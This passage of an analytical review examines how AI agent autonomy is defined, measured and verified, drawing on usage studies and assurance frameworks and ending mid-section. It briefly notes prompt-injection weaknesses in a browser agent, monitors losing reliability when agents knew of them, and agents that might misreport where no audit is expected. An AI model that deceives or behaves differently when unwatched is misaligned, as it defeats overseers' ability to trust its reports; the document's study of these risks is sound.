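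The levels also give little information about anyone except the user. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a paper on what workers need from AI, observes that the person who works with an AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy, and may not benefit from it or bear the responsibility. At the invoice company, a manager decided that the clerk would be an approver. The clerk can reject a payment, but can't change the rule about which payments need approval or how many arrive in an hour.

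### Measuring the help an agent needs

If autonomy is a design decision, an ordinary benchmark score can't measure it. Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation instead measures the least help the agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, T, and uses that to assign an autonomy level.

If the agent reaches T on all the main tasks without help, it counts as L5. Otherwise, a standby user acts as an approver, mostly approving or rejecting actions. If that isn't enough, the user gives advice as a consultant would, and so on down the levels. The user logs every intervention, and the evaluators use the log to assign a level once the agent passes.

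Suppose the invoice company sets T at 95%. Alone, the agent handles 88% of test invoices correctly. With a clerk who can reject a payment and send it back, it reaches 93%. When the clerk also answers questions, such as whether a supplier has really moved to a new bank, it reaches 97%, so evaluators rate it L3. Testing an agent that needed an operator would take five rounds. To save money, evaluators can start at the level they expect and then try more or less help.

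The standby user can be another AI system, which is cheaper than a person but may behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) uses a benchmark of retail and airline customer service to argue that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human ones. If a simulated clerk volunteered facts that a real clerk would have to look up, the agent would seem to need less help than it does.

Evaluators must also decide which help should count against the agent. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) scores autonomy from a record of the conversation and the agent's use of tools. It lowers the score when the user has to redirect the agent or correct the order of its steps, but not when the agent asks for something essential that only the user knows. An assisted evaluation could use the same rule so that an agent doesn't gain by guessing instead of asking.

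More seriously, the result depends on T. If the company lowers T to 85%, its agent rises from L3 to L5. If it raises T to 98%, the agent falls below L3. The agent's design is the same in both cases, so the evaluation can't be measuring design alone.

It is in fact closely related to the capability measure of Wang and colleagues, who look for the most complex task an agent can complete without help. Let S(k, u) be the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k when the user's involvement is u, with u = 0 for no involvement. The two measures are then

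Wang and colleagues: max { k : S(k, 0) ≥ H }

Feng and colleagues: min { u : S(k, u) ≥ T }

Autonomy can be measured by the hardest tasks an agent can do without help, or by the least help it needs to do a given set of tasks. Both measures depend on how capable the agent is.

Design does affect the second measure, but its effect is hard to separate from that of skill. An excellent agent that must wait for approval before each payment will fail the first round, because nobody is there to approve, and pass the second. A weaker agent without that restriction may also fail alone and pass with an approver who catches its mistakes. The test would rate both L4. Worse, an agent that often gets things wrong and never stops to ask could earn a low level because it needs so much correction, although in use it would act like an L5 agent. The test is therefore a poor basis for the autonomy certificates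 that Feng and colleagues propose, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate.

Defenders of the permission view can answer this with two tests. To check the design, an assessor would leave the agent's software unchanged, record when the agent stops for the user, and try to make it act without stopping. The second test, the assisted evaluation, would show how much autonomy the agent's skill could support at a given success rate. That result is evidence about capability, although anyone deciding what to permit needs to know it.

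### ExxonMobil's two scales

Zheng and colleagues' review process gives a system separate ratings for what it can do (C1 to C5) and what it is permitted to do (A1 to A5).

| Step | What the system can do (C) | What people allow it to do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognize patterns or return a result when called | "Hands on": a person invokes it for each small task |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise | "Instructions on": it recommends, and people carry everything out |
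| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete tasks that people define | "Eyes on": it acts under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | "Mind on": people set goals and limits but don't approve each step |
| 5 | Monitor itself, adapt and run a whole operation | "Mind off": people set policies, and it decides within them |

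Reviewers first rate a system's capability, which limits its autonomy level, so a C3 system can have at most A3. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable, given the potential impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they consider a lower level. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

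They describe two systems the company has deployed, each one step below its ceiling. One manages data from drilling sensors. A central agent receives a request such as "find and fix data gaps" and passes parts of the work to specialized agents, which find the gap, check the logs for the cause and start a job to fill the missing data. Each specialized agent is at C3 by itself, but the reviewers rate the whole system at C4 because the agents together can break a goal into steps and carry them out.

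The company runs it at A3, with a person monitoring the outcomes and approving consequential actions. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data or waste a lot of computing power, but the system may act because people can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs. A2, where it would only recommend repairs, was also a reasonable option. Zheng and colleagues say the company could move between A2 and A3 as its confidence or its ability to undo mistakes changed, without rating the capability again.

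The other system helps engineers who run oil and gas fields and have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. It searches databases, interprets engineering drawings and calculates the equipment size a well needs. The reviewers rate it at C3 because it sends each question to a single specialist along an established route rather than planning an open-ended job. It runs at A2, which means it gives advice and people take every action. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent source of truth, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. The answers also often depend on experience that nobody has written down.

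Reversibility and checkability are good reasons for treating the two systems differently, but reversibility depends on checkability. Zheng and colleagues warn that a bad repair job can lower the quality of the drilling data without anyone noticing. The company can only reverse a mistake that somebody has noticed, so the first system's safety depends heavily on those checks against reliable records. In the second system, an engineer may catch a flawed recommendation, but the same lack of an independent check that rules out A3 also makes the engineer's review less certain. The paper gives no error or incident rates for either system, so the two cases show how the company reasoned but not whether it chose the right levels.

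The ceiling is also harder to defend than the separation. Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may receive more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but their table limits a C1 system to A1 whatever its scope. Feng and colleagues would let a simple calculating agent run all day unsupervised. That seems right, because a narrow system can be extremely dependable at its one task. A better ceiling would depend on how well the system does the particular job, not on how many kinds of task it can do.

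### Capability that unlocks autonomy

Morris and colleagues had already proposed a looser connection in *Position* (2023), a paper on measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They list six levels of autonomy: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent. The role names can cause confusion because Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for the user, not the AI.

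Greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but doesn't require anyone to use them. Morris and colleagues thought full autonomy was likely to need a general system that performs at least as well as the top 1% of skilled adults. Even when a higher level is available, a lower one may suit the purpose better. For example, a driving examiner will want a candidate to drive without automation even when fully self-driving cars are widely available. A general system can also be much better at some tasks than others, which unlocks more autonomy for those tasks alone.

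Unlocking is a prediction about which uses of AI can succeed once deployed, whereas ExxonMobil's ceiling is a rule for reviewers. In 2023 Morris and colleagues described autonomous personal assistants as "not yet unlocked". By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues were rating browser agents on sale to the public at L4 to L5. Either the bar for unlocking was too high, or companies had granted autonomy before the technology was ready for it.

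It is hard to say which explanation is right because the two scales don't match exactly. Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at their top level acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when needed. A browser agent that runs unattended but lacks those qualities would be at L5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but not on Morris and colleagues' older one. The top level of the older scale therefore already includes some of what a company would want to verify before leaving an agent unsupervised.

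### Reading the design from the code

If autonomy depends on how developers design an agent, we can look for it in the agent's code. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scores each application as low, middle or high on five attributes. Two attributes concern the system's impact: which actions it can take and in what environment. The other three concern oversight, which covers how the developers organize the agents' interactions, when the system consults a person and whether anyone can see what it is doing.

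Several of the scores each depend on a single setting. AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always", "terminate" or "never". Another setting determines whether the code an agent writes runs in a container, which keeps it from directly altering the rest of the computer. The inspectors can read these settings without running the agent, so the method takes little effort and can't set off a harmful action.

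Seven of the ten applications scored high for human involvement, the level for agents that never consult the user. Eight scored high for actions because they could run arbitrary code. Three researchers did the scoring, and their overall agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was similar for human involvement (0.65) but much lower for actions (0.30), partly because developers can add custom tools that are harder to assess.

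Most of the developers had kept AutoGen's default settings for oversight, which complicates the idea that autonomy is a *deliberate* design decision. A developer who never looks at these settings still grants the agent some autonomy, but the people who wrote the framework mostly decided how much.

A setting can also be misleading. An application with human input set to "always" may still continue after a delay if its developer has supplied an automatic reply. One agent may consult the user while several others work for it unchecked. Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how agents and users interact, and accept inspection only as a preliminary step. The objection is fair, but inspection shows what the developers decided more directly than an assisted evaluation does, because an inspector can find an approval step whether or not the agent would do well without it. The scores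 for actions and environment are better kept separate from the rest, since they describe what Feng and colleagues call agency.

### When nobody holds authority

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* defines an agent as autonomous only if no principal keeps authority over it. The definition relies on the idea of a "mandate", a record of what the agent may do on a principal's behalf, which the principal created and can revoke. An agent with a mandate is "delegated" rather than autonomous. For example, a self-driving car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, even if nobody touches the wheel.

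A company can own an agent without holding a mandate over it. It might pay for the agent's computers and be able to switch it off, yet have no authority over the goals the agent pursues. That agent would be autonomous despite having an owner. The two powers can also belong to different parties. When a vendor operates an agent on a customer's instructions, the customer can revoke the agent's authority and the vendor can shut it down.

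Defining autonomy by what an agent is permitted to do helps in working out who is answerable. It also gives a clear rule that when agents hand work to other agents, authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. If a company lets its agent pay up to £5,000, that agent can't authorize a helper to pay £6,000.

The definition is much less useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent. One invoice agent may need approval for every payment while another runs unchecked for a year, and the definition classes both as delegated. Oddly, if the company revoked the mandate and the agent carried on paying suppliers, the agent would apparently become autonomous on losing its permission. For Feng and colleagues, taking permission away reduces autonomy. The two accounts use the same word for nearly opposite conditions, so a law or contract that mentions "autonomous agents" needs to state which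 it means.

### Permission without evidence

The most serious objection to the permission view is that people can grant permission for poor reasons. Staufer and colleagues placed Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, at L4 to L5, the highest autonomy in their index, but they found no safety evaluations of the agent itself and no third-party testing. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents in the index, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

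The index relies on public information and correspondence with developers, so it may miss tests that companies ran but didn't publish. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, in which an agent treats text on a web page as an instruction, but security researchers still found several such weaknesses in Comet in 2025. The index describes the market at the end of that year, and products may have changed since.

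Research systems show a similar gap, though their developers have been more cautious. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that help keep online services running in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*. They recorded what each system did in its evaluation, not what its designers hoped it would do, and graded the evidence separately. Of 22 systems based on language models, 14 only advised people and six could investigate but not change anything. The other two could make changes within tight limits. One had a user study and the other had results from test environments, but neither had a controlled comparison of outcomes in a live service.

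Defenders reply that a definition of permission was never meant to justify permission. Comet's developers let it act alone, whether or not they should have, and people need a word for this to object to it. If "autonomous" applied only to agents whose testing justified letting them act alone, an untested agent running unsupervised wouldn't count as autonomous, which would be confusing and probably dangerous. Zheng and colleagues also connect permission to responsibility, since they define the allowed level by how much accountability the organization is willing to assume.

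I think this reply succeeds, but accepting it means giving up any claim that the permission level shows whether to leave an agent alone. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* calls capability and access permission "insufficient bases for delegation". Its example is an agent that trades securities under assumptions about market volatility. A severe disruption can make those assumptions false, and the case for letting the agent trade alone then fails, even though neither the agent nor its written permissions have changed.

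### Limits that exist only on paper

A permission also has to correspond to a mechanism in the system. If the invoice company only instructed the agent to ask before paying more than £5,000, the limit would depend on the model following the instruction every time and reading every amount correctly.

Safin and Balta describe ways to build limits into the system. A "checkpoint" pauses the work at a fixed step, however confident the agent is. With "escalation", the agent itself must stop when it is unsure or the request is outside its scope. Escalation interrupts people less, but an agent that is confidently wrong won't escalate. Developers can also restrict the agent's tools, or have it prepare changes for a person to commit later.

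At the invoice company, a checkpoint outside the model would stop a £6,000 payment whatever the model had concluded. It wouldn't stop the payments if the supplier split the bill into two £3,000 invoices, since each is within the limit. However strictly the company enforced that limit, it would need a different rule to catch split bills, such as a daily maximum for each supplier.

Feng and colleagues require an emergency off-switch at L5, where the user has no other way to intervene. But Staufer and colleagues found four agents that acted autonomously with no documented way to stop them.

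Defenders can respond by counting only the limits that the system enforces. This fits their account, because Feng and colleagues list the controls each level must have, and an agent without them doesn't belong at that level, whatever its developer claims. By this count, the company whose limit exists only in the agent's instructions has granted more autonomy than it thinks.

That works well for controls on the agent, but several of the five levels also depend on what the user does. The company can make its agent wait until the clerk clicks "approve", but the agent's design can't guarantee that the clerk has read the invoice.

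## How much autonomy do agents exercise in practice?

When a clerk stops opening the invoices an agent handles, the agent becomes more autonomous even though its software and permissions haven't changed. Neither benchmarks nor the agent's settings would show this. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic calls autonomy "an emergent characteristic of a deployment", shaped by the model, the user and the product. The model may stop to ask a question, the user may interrupt it, and the product determines whether it waits for approval by default. On this view, the developer controls only part of an agent's autonomy, and tests before release can't show the rest. Feng and colleagues instead treat autonomy as the developer's decision.

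Anthropic measured autonomy in use with two sets of data. The first comes from Claude Code, its agent for programmers. Because Anthropic makes Claude Code, it can follow a session from start to finish. The second comes from the interface through which thousands of other companies build Claude into their software. Anthropic can't reliably link one request to the next there, so it studied 998,481 separate "tool calls", each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect privacy, Claude classified the data and researchers did not read it.

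### How long agents run before they stop

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and this barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

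The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that more than capability was changing. Users may have come to trust the tool or tried more ambitious projects, and the product was also improving. Anthropic calls turn length an imperfect proxy for autonomy. For example, a better model may finish the same job sooner, and the shorter turn would look like a loss of autonomy.

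Two later studies timed Claude Code with other groups of users. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with various coding agents, mostly Claude Code, from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from Jellyfish's client companies.

| Study | Whose Claude Code turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
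|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users, to early 2026 | About 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes at its peak |
| Baumann and colleagues | Open-source programmers, to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Client companies, to April 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish found the same basic pattern, in which most turns were very short and a few were very long. The exact times are harder to compare, since Jellyfish counts even the briefest turn as a minute and includes time when the agent was idle. Growth was also less smooth in the Jellyfish data. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, the longest turns spiked above 150 minutes, then settled near 90. New models may therefore affect turn length more than the February data suggested.

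A long turn can also contain little work. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) reports timings from a night in which agents added 11 features to a phone app in 14.6 hours. The model was working for 26% of that time. A second agent approved each plan and merged the finished code, so none of the approvals came from a person.

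### From approving actions to monitoring

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, which suggests they had not given up on oversight. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

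That is plausible, but other things could produce the same numbers. Some users may have just discovered the setting, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment, but in the other 91% of turns, the work may have gone well or the user may not have been watching.

Anthropic also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, because people can test it before release. The invoice company can't test a payment before sending it, so a clerk who monitors payments instead of approving them may notice a mistake only after the money has gone.

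Later figures show the move away from approval more clearly than the move to monitoring. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. They seem to give more attention to decisions about what to do.

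Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, while Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. Each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts here are people who understand the task, even if they are new to Claude Code, so this comparison differs from the February one. The result suggests that people who know what they want can leave more of the work to the agent.

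On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began changing the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans so that an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. A new user who never opens the settings therefore gives the agent more autonomy than a similar user did in July. The agent is still supervised, because the check can block its actions, but a person is involved less often. Automatic approval will also be weaker evidence that users trust the agent, since many will have it without choosing it.

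### When the agent stops itself

In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In about 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in another 11% it sought approval or confirmation. Anthropic sees these pauses as a way for the agent to limit its own autonomy, but cautions that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments.

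The independent data did not support this finding. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in about 4.5%. They used only Claude Code sessions for this comparison, so a different product can't explain the disagreement. The users were different, and the two studies may have counted questions differently. Until somebody resolves this, relying on the agent to ask for help when it needs it would be unwise.

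Users in the Stanford data pushed back after the agent had finished on about 46% of prompts, by giving a correction, rejecting the work or reporting that it had failed. The rate was about the same when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so people who let an agent write nearly all their code don't necessarily stop judging the result.

### What the tool calls show

The tool calls cover a wider range of agents. Anthropic found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%), probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical as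 the number of steps grows.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked Claude's classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes detected involvement where there was none. For instance, it could be misled by a message that a person had written but the agent was only moderating. The figure may also miss some human involvement, because customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests with no real consequences.

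Anthropic counted actions, not jobs, so the low share of irreversible actions doesn't mean that few jobs include one. If the invoice agent takes 125 steps to process each batch and the last is a payment that the company can't recall, only 0.8% of its actions are irreversible, but every batch includes one. Counting actions also gives more weight to agents that take many steps, as programming agents do. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and no other field exceeded a few percent, so the averages are weak evidence about agents in finance or medicine.

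### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It bases this on the smooth growth in the longest turns and on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled, while their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

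This shows that staff were getting better results with less intervention. But the models and the product were also changing, so the agent's abilities may have grown as fast as its freedom. An overhang is a gap at a single point in time, so researchers could look for one by giving the same model similar tasks under closer and looser supervision. If the results were just as good under looser supervision, some of the closer supervision was unnecessary.

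Comparing turn lengths directly with time horizons can overstate how much of an agent's capability goes unused, because time horizons are measured in human working time and, as METR notes, agents usually work several times faster. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 at the time was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn was about 42 minutes. But an agent that worked seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so a 42-minute turn could already use almost the whole time horizon.

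An agent is expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50% time horizon, so giving it shorter jobs may also be justified caution. The length of a turn also depends on the request. Even an extremely capable model doesn't need an hour to tell a programmer what a function does.

Anthropic says that its Claude Code measure and METR's are not directly comparable. METR tests a model in an idealized setting with no human interaction and no real-world consequences, whereas in Claude Code the agent pauses and users interrupt it. In a footnote, Anthropic says it doesn't try to reason across the two measures and includes the comparison only to explain why its numbers are so much lower. Yet in the main text it says that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The footnote is right, so that claim needs other evidence.

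Better evidence comes from people who use the same product in different settings. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. On 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours a day, which is possible because several agents can run at once. Use was much lower elsewhere. About 67% of Codex users in other organizations never ran two agents at once that week, compared with about 11% at OpenAI. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the model can do, it would look similar wherever the same model was available.

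Some outside users could therefore probably delegate more, but they aren't necessarily all too cautious. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits and know the tools unusually well. A company with confidential records, or with nobody free to check the output, may have good reasons to run fewer agents. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* asked why AI hadn't automated more work when the best systems could already do roughly hour-long tasks half the time. It said underuse might be part of the answer but gave more weight to the systems' limits.

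Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of suitable controls. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed software developers about giving agents more autonomy. Reliability came up in 66% of the responses, but requests for bounded, observable or reversible agents also appeared in 59%. One developer wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access or delete without having to supervise every action, which a better model alone wouldn't make possible.

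People are delegating larger jobs to agents. Johnston and colleagues report that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A model estimated the length of each task as the time an experienced person would need. The figures count requests, so they reflect what people hoped the agent could do, and it may have failed at some of these tasks.

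### Letting go without being right to

An agent that fails without anyone noticing can run for as long, and with as few interruptions, as one that succeeds. *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (Gorman, 2026) examines claims that coding agents worked unaided for hours or days. Where Gorman was reasonably sure that nobody had intervened, he found that the agents hadn't done the work reliably. He relied on mutation testing, which introduces faults into code to see whether the project's tests catch them. His cases show why a long run is weak evidence of success, but he is a sceptic and gives no failure rate, so they don't show how common the problem is.

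In a more systematic study, Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code changes and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 when humans wrote all of it. The agent's extra freedom may not be the cause, because people may use agents for different kinds of project. Still, sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, which had the worst security record, grew from under 20% of the total in February to over 50% in recent months.

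Logs also provide little evidence of how carefully people are watching. Jellyfish Research reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns, meaning that the human was active for at most 30% of the time. But Jellyfish defines a turn as the stretch between human inputs, so a long turn will almost always score low. Someone silently reading every line would look the same in the data as someone who was away. Logs can overstate supervision too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who found monitoring more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand, and a log would record those approvals as human involvement.

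The figures may leave out the most autonomous agents. Anthropic's turn lengths cover only interactive sessions, and Johnston and colleagues exclude turns that run as part of a batch script. Anthropic's study of expertise also excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. For example, none of these run times would include an invoice agent that starts whenever an email arrives.

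If the company recorded everything its agent did, it would learn that the clerk looked at only 6 of last month's 800 payments. To find out whether that was wise, someone would have to check a sample of the other 794.

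## What does it mean for unsupervised operation to be verified?

Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the 794 payments that the clerk never looked at against the order, the delivery record and the supplier's bank details, and finds all 100 correct. This suggests that the agent did well last month. But the company also needs evidence about whether it will pay correctly next month, when nobody will check the payments, the invoices will be different and one of them may be forged.

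Several authors, writing mostly about robots, vehicles or research software, each argue for some of the requirements that such evidence must meet before unsupervised operation counts as verified.

### Capability and assurance

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a doctoral thesis on robots, calls the underlying problem the "capability–assurance gap". Capability is what a robot can accomplish and how widely. Assurance is the evidence and reasoning that support confidence in its behaviour under stated conditions. A robot can become much more capable without any gain in assurance. It may recognize every object an instruction mentions and still fetch the wrong book, and a high success rate doesn't show that it obeyed every constraint on a particular run. Similarly, if the company's test only compares sums and bank accounts, an invoice agent can score 97% while paying for goods that haven't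 arrived.

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that passing the human driving test is not enough for an AI system to be permitted to drive. The test covers only a small sample of behaviour, and for the rest examiners assume that a human candidate has a mental model of the world, understands the traffic rules and can make ethical judgments in situations the test didn't include. These assumptions need evidence when the candidate is an AI system.

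Sifakis therefore divides trustworthiness into behavioural properties, which an observer can define from inputs and outputs, and cognitive properties, which concern what the agent knows and how it uses that knowledge to decide. He also treats autonomy and trust as properties of a whole system, according to *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (Tzitzikas, Ntarmos and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by participants in a summit where he gave a keynote. A system can fail even when each of its parts works as designed. Sifakis describes a fleet of self-driving cars that blocked an intersection for hours because each car followed its own program and no single car could clear the jam. Similarly, a company that tests only the model inside its invoice agent could miss an outdated bank account in the agent's memory.

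The cognitive half of this account is hard to satisfy. Sifakis says assessing it requires access to an agent's knowledge and reasoning, which current systems generally don't provide in a form people can inspect. He also says people shouldn't deploy a system where trust is essential unless they can establish both kinds of property. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly every current agent from important work.

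That seems too strict for some narrow jobs. Sifakis himself distinguishes systems for which a mathematical rule can define correctness from systems whose outputs need human interpretation. The invoice agent's work includes both kinds of output. A payment is correct if the sum, account and delivery all match the records and nobody has paid the invoice before, so behavioural tests can provide much of the evidence. But a person has to judge whether the agent's note to the clerk is clear and fair. Even for payments, Sifakis is right that a finite set of tests can expose a fault but can't prove that none exists.

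### What the evidence has to cover

**Acceptable results under stated conditions.** The company has to decide what counts as acceptable, and the standard depends on the stakes. Sifakis notes that some safety-critical systems must fail no more than about once in 100 million hours of operation, which would be far too strict for paying office suppliers. The company also has to specify which system it is assessing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that this should often be the complete deployed system, including its memory, tools and credentials, because evidence from one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, cites a case in which browser agents attempted harmful actions that their underlying models refused to help with in a chat.

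**Noticing errors.** Quartey points out that a command to close a robot's gripper is not evidence that the robot is holding the book. Similarly, an instruction to the bank is not evidence that the supplier has the money, since the bank may have rejected the transfer. Quartey's robot skills generate predictions of their effects along with movements, so planning software can track progress and revise the plan. Quartey warns that these predictions are not independent measurements. If the invoice agent marks a bill as paid because it expects the transfer to succeed, it has not checked whether the transfer succeeded.

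**Correction or a safe fallback.** When an action fails, Quartey's planner can choose another skill or change the order of the steps. If there is no good way to continue, the agent needs a fallback. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines robustness as the ability to keep functioning after a fault or a bad input, possibly at a lower level of service. If the delivery records go offline, the invoice agent could keep matching invoices to orders but hold every payment. An agent that kept paying without the records would also meet this definition, so robustness alone isn't enough. An agent that can't repair a mistake may still be safe to leave alone if it reliably stops in time, though how well current agents find their own mistakes is an empirical question.

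**Truthful reporting.** Sifakis gives a formal condition for dishonesty. An agent x is dishonest about a statement p if

says(x, p) ∧ knows(x, ¬p)

An agent is dishonest when it asserts something that its own knowledge represents as false. If the invoice agent reports that 60 chairs arrived when only 50 did, the report alone doesn't show whether the agent was dishonest or misread the delivery record. The company loses money either way, but the difference matters for predicting future errors. An audit will probably find misreadings at about the rate they occur, but a dishonest agent might misreport mainly where it expects no audit. Current language models have no explicit store of knowledge where the company could look up what the agent "knows", so in practice it has to compare the agent's reports with records that the agent can't alter.

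Test results are useful for judging unsupervised work only if the agent behaves the same way when nobody is watching. Sifakis describes a similar requirement, which he calls consistency. It means that situations equivalent in every respect relevant to a decision should lead to similar solutions. He doesn't apply it to being watched, but whether a clerk is looking is irrelevant to whether an invoice is genuine, so a consistent agent would ignore it. Ding and colleagues report a study in which monitors became less reliable when the agents knew about them. The company could test for this by auditing a random sample of ordinary payments, without giving the agent any sign of which ones, and comparing the error rate with that of its announced tests.

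**Evidence that others can inspect.** Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them, but the execution logs or random seeds for only 38%. Random seeds are the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices. An outsider can read most of these systems' code but would struggle to reproduce a particular result. For the invoice agent, inspectable evidence would include the test invoices, the scoring rules and a log of every attempt, including failures.

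Tzitzikas and colleagues add that developers should state which level of assurance each capability has: statistical, semantic or formal. A company might be able to prove that its payment software never sends more than £5,000 without approval. It could check every payment against a rule that the recipient must be a registered supplier, which is closer to semantic assurance. But it will probably have only statistical evidence that the agent recognizes forged invoices. Reporting only that the agent "passed verification" would hide these differences.

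### A compact statement

These requirements can be combined into one statement. It is a reconstruction, and none of these authors gives it in this form. For agent version v, task class T and operating conditions D, the evidence supports, at confidence 1 − δ, that

P(unacceptable outcome without supervision | v, T, D) ≤ ε

| Symbol | Meaning | The invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| v | The exact version of the agent | This model with this harness, memory, set of tools and instructions |
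| T | The class of tasks | Paying invoices of up to £5,000 in pounds from registered suppliers |
| D | The operating conditions | The company's usual mix of invoices, including some forgeries, with the order and delivery records online |
| Unacceptable outcome | What the company can't tolerate | A payment to the wrong account, a double payment or a false entry in the records |
| ε | The highest acceptable probability of such an outcome | 1 in 1,000 invoices |
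| δ | The acceptable risk that the evidence is misleading | 5%, so the confidence is 95% |

ε limits how often the agent may fail. At 800 invoices a month, a limit of 1 in 1,000 allows an average of almost ten unacceptable outcomes a year. δ limits how often the assessment may wrongly pass an agent. Here, an agent whose true failure rate is above ε has at most a 5% chance of passing. The chance that an agent that passes is safe also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The company needs more testing if it lowers either ε or δ.

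Noticing errors, correcting them and reporting truthfully all affect the probability on the left, because they determine whether a slip becomes an unacceptable outcome. An invoice that the agent holds with an accurate note doesn't count against it. Consistent conduct matters because without it, a result from a supervised test is weak evidence of a probability "without supervision". Evidence "supports" the bound only if people outside the test team can inspect it. Otherwise, they have only the team's word that the bound holds.

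Like a success rate, a single ε counts all failures equally, so the company could set separate limits, perhaps 1 in 100 for double payments and 1 in 10,000 for payments to the wrong account. An average also doesn't show whether failures happen close together. Ten bad payments in a year give the same rate whether they are spread out or all happen on one afternoon, but ten on one afternoon could leave the company unable to pay its staff.

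Fraud is a harder problem for the formula because a criminal who gets one forgery through will send more like it, and the mix of invoices will no longer match the test. D therefore has to specify the kinds of attack the agent must withstand, and the bound doesn't apply to an attacker who has found a better attack.

### How strong a check the task allows

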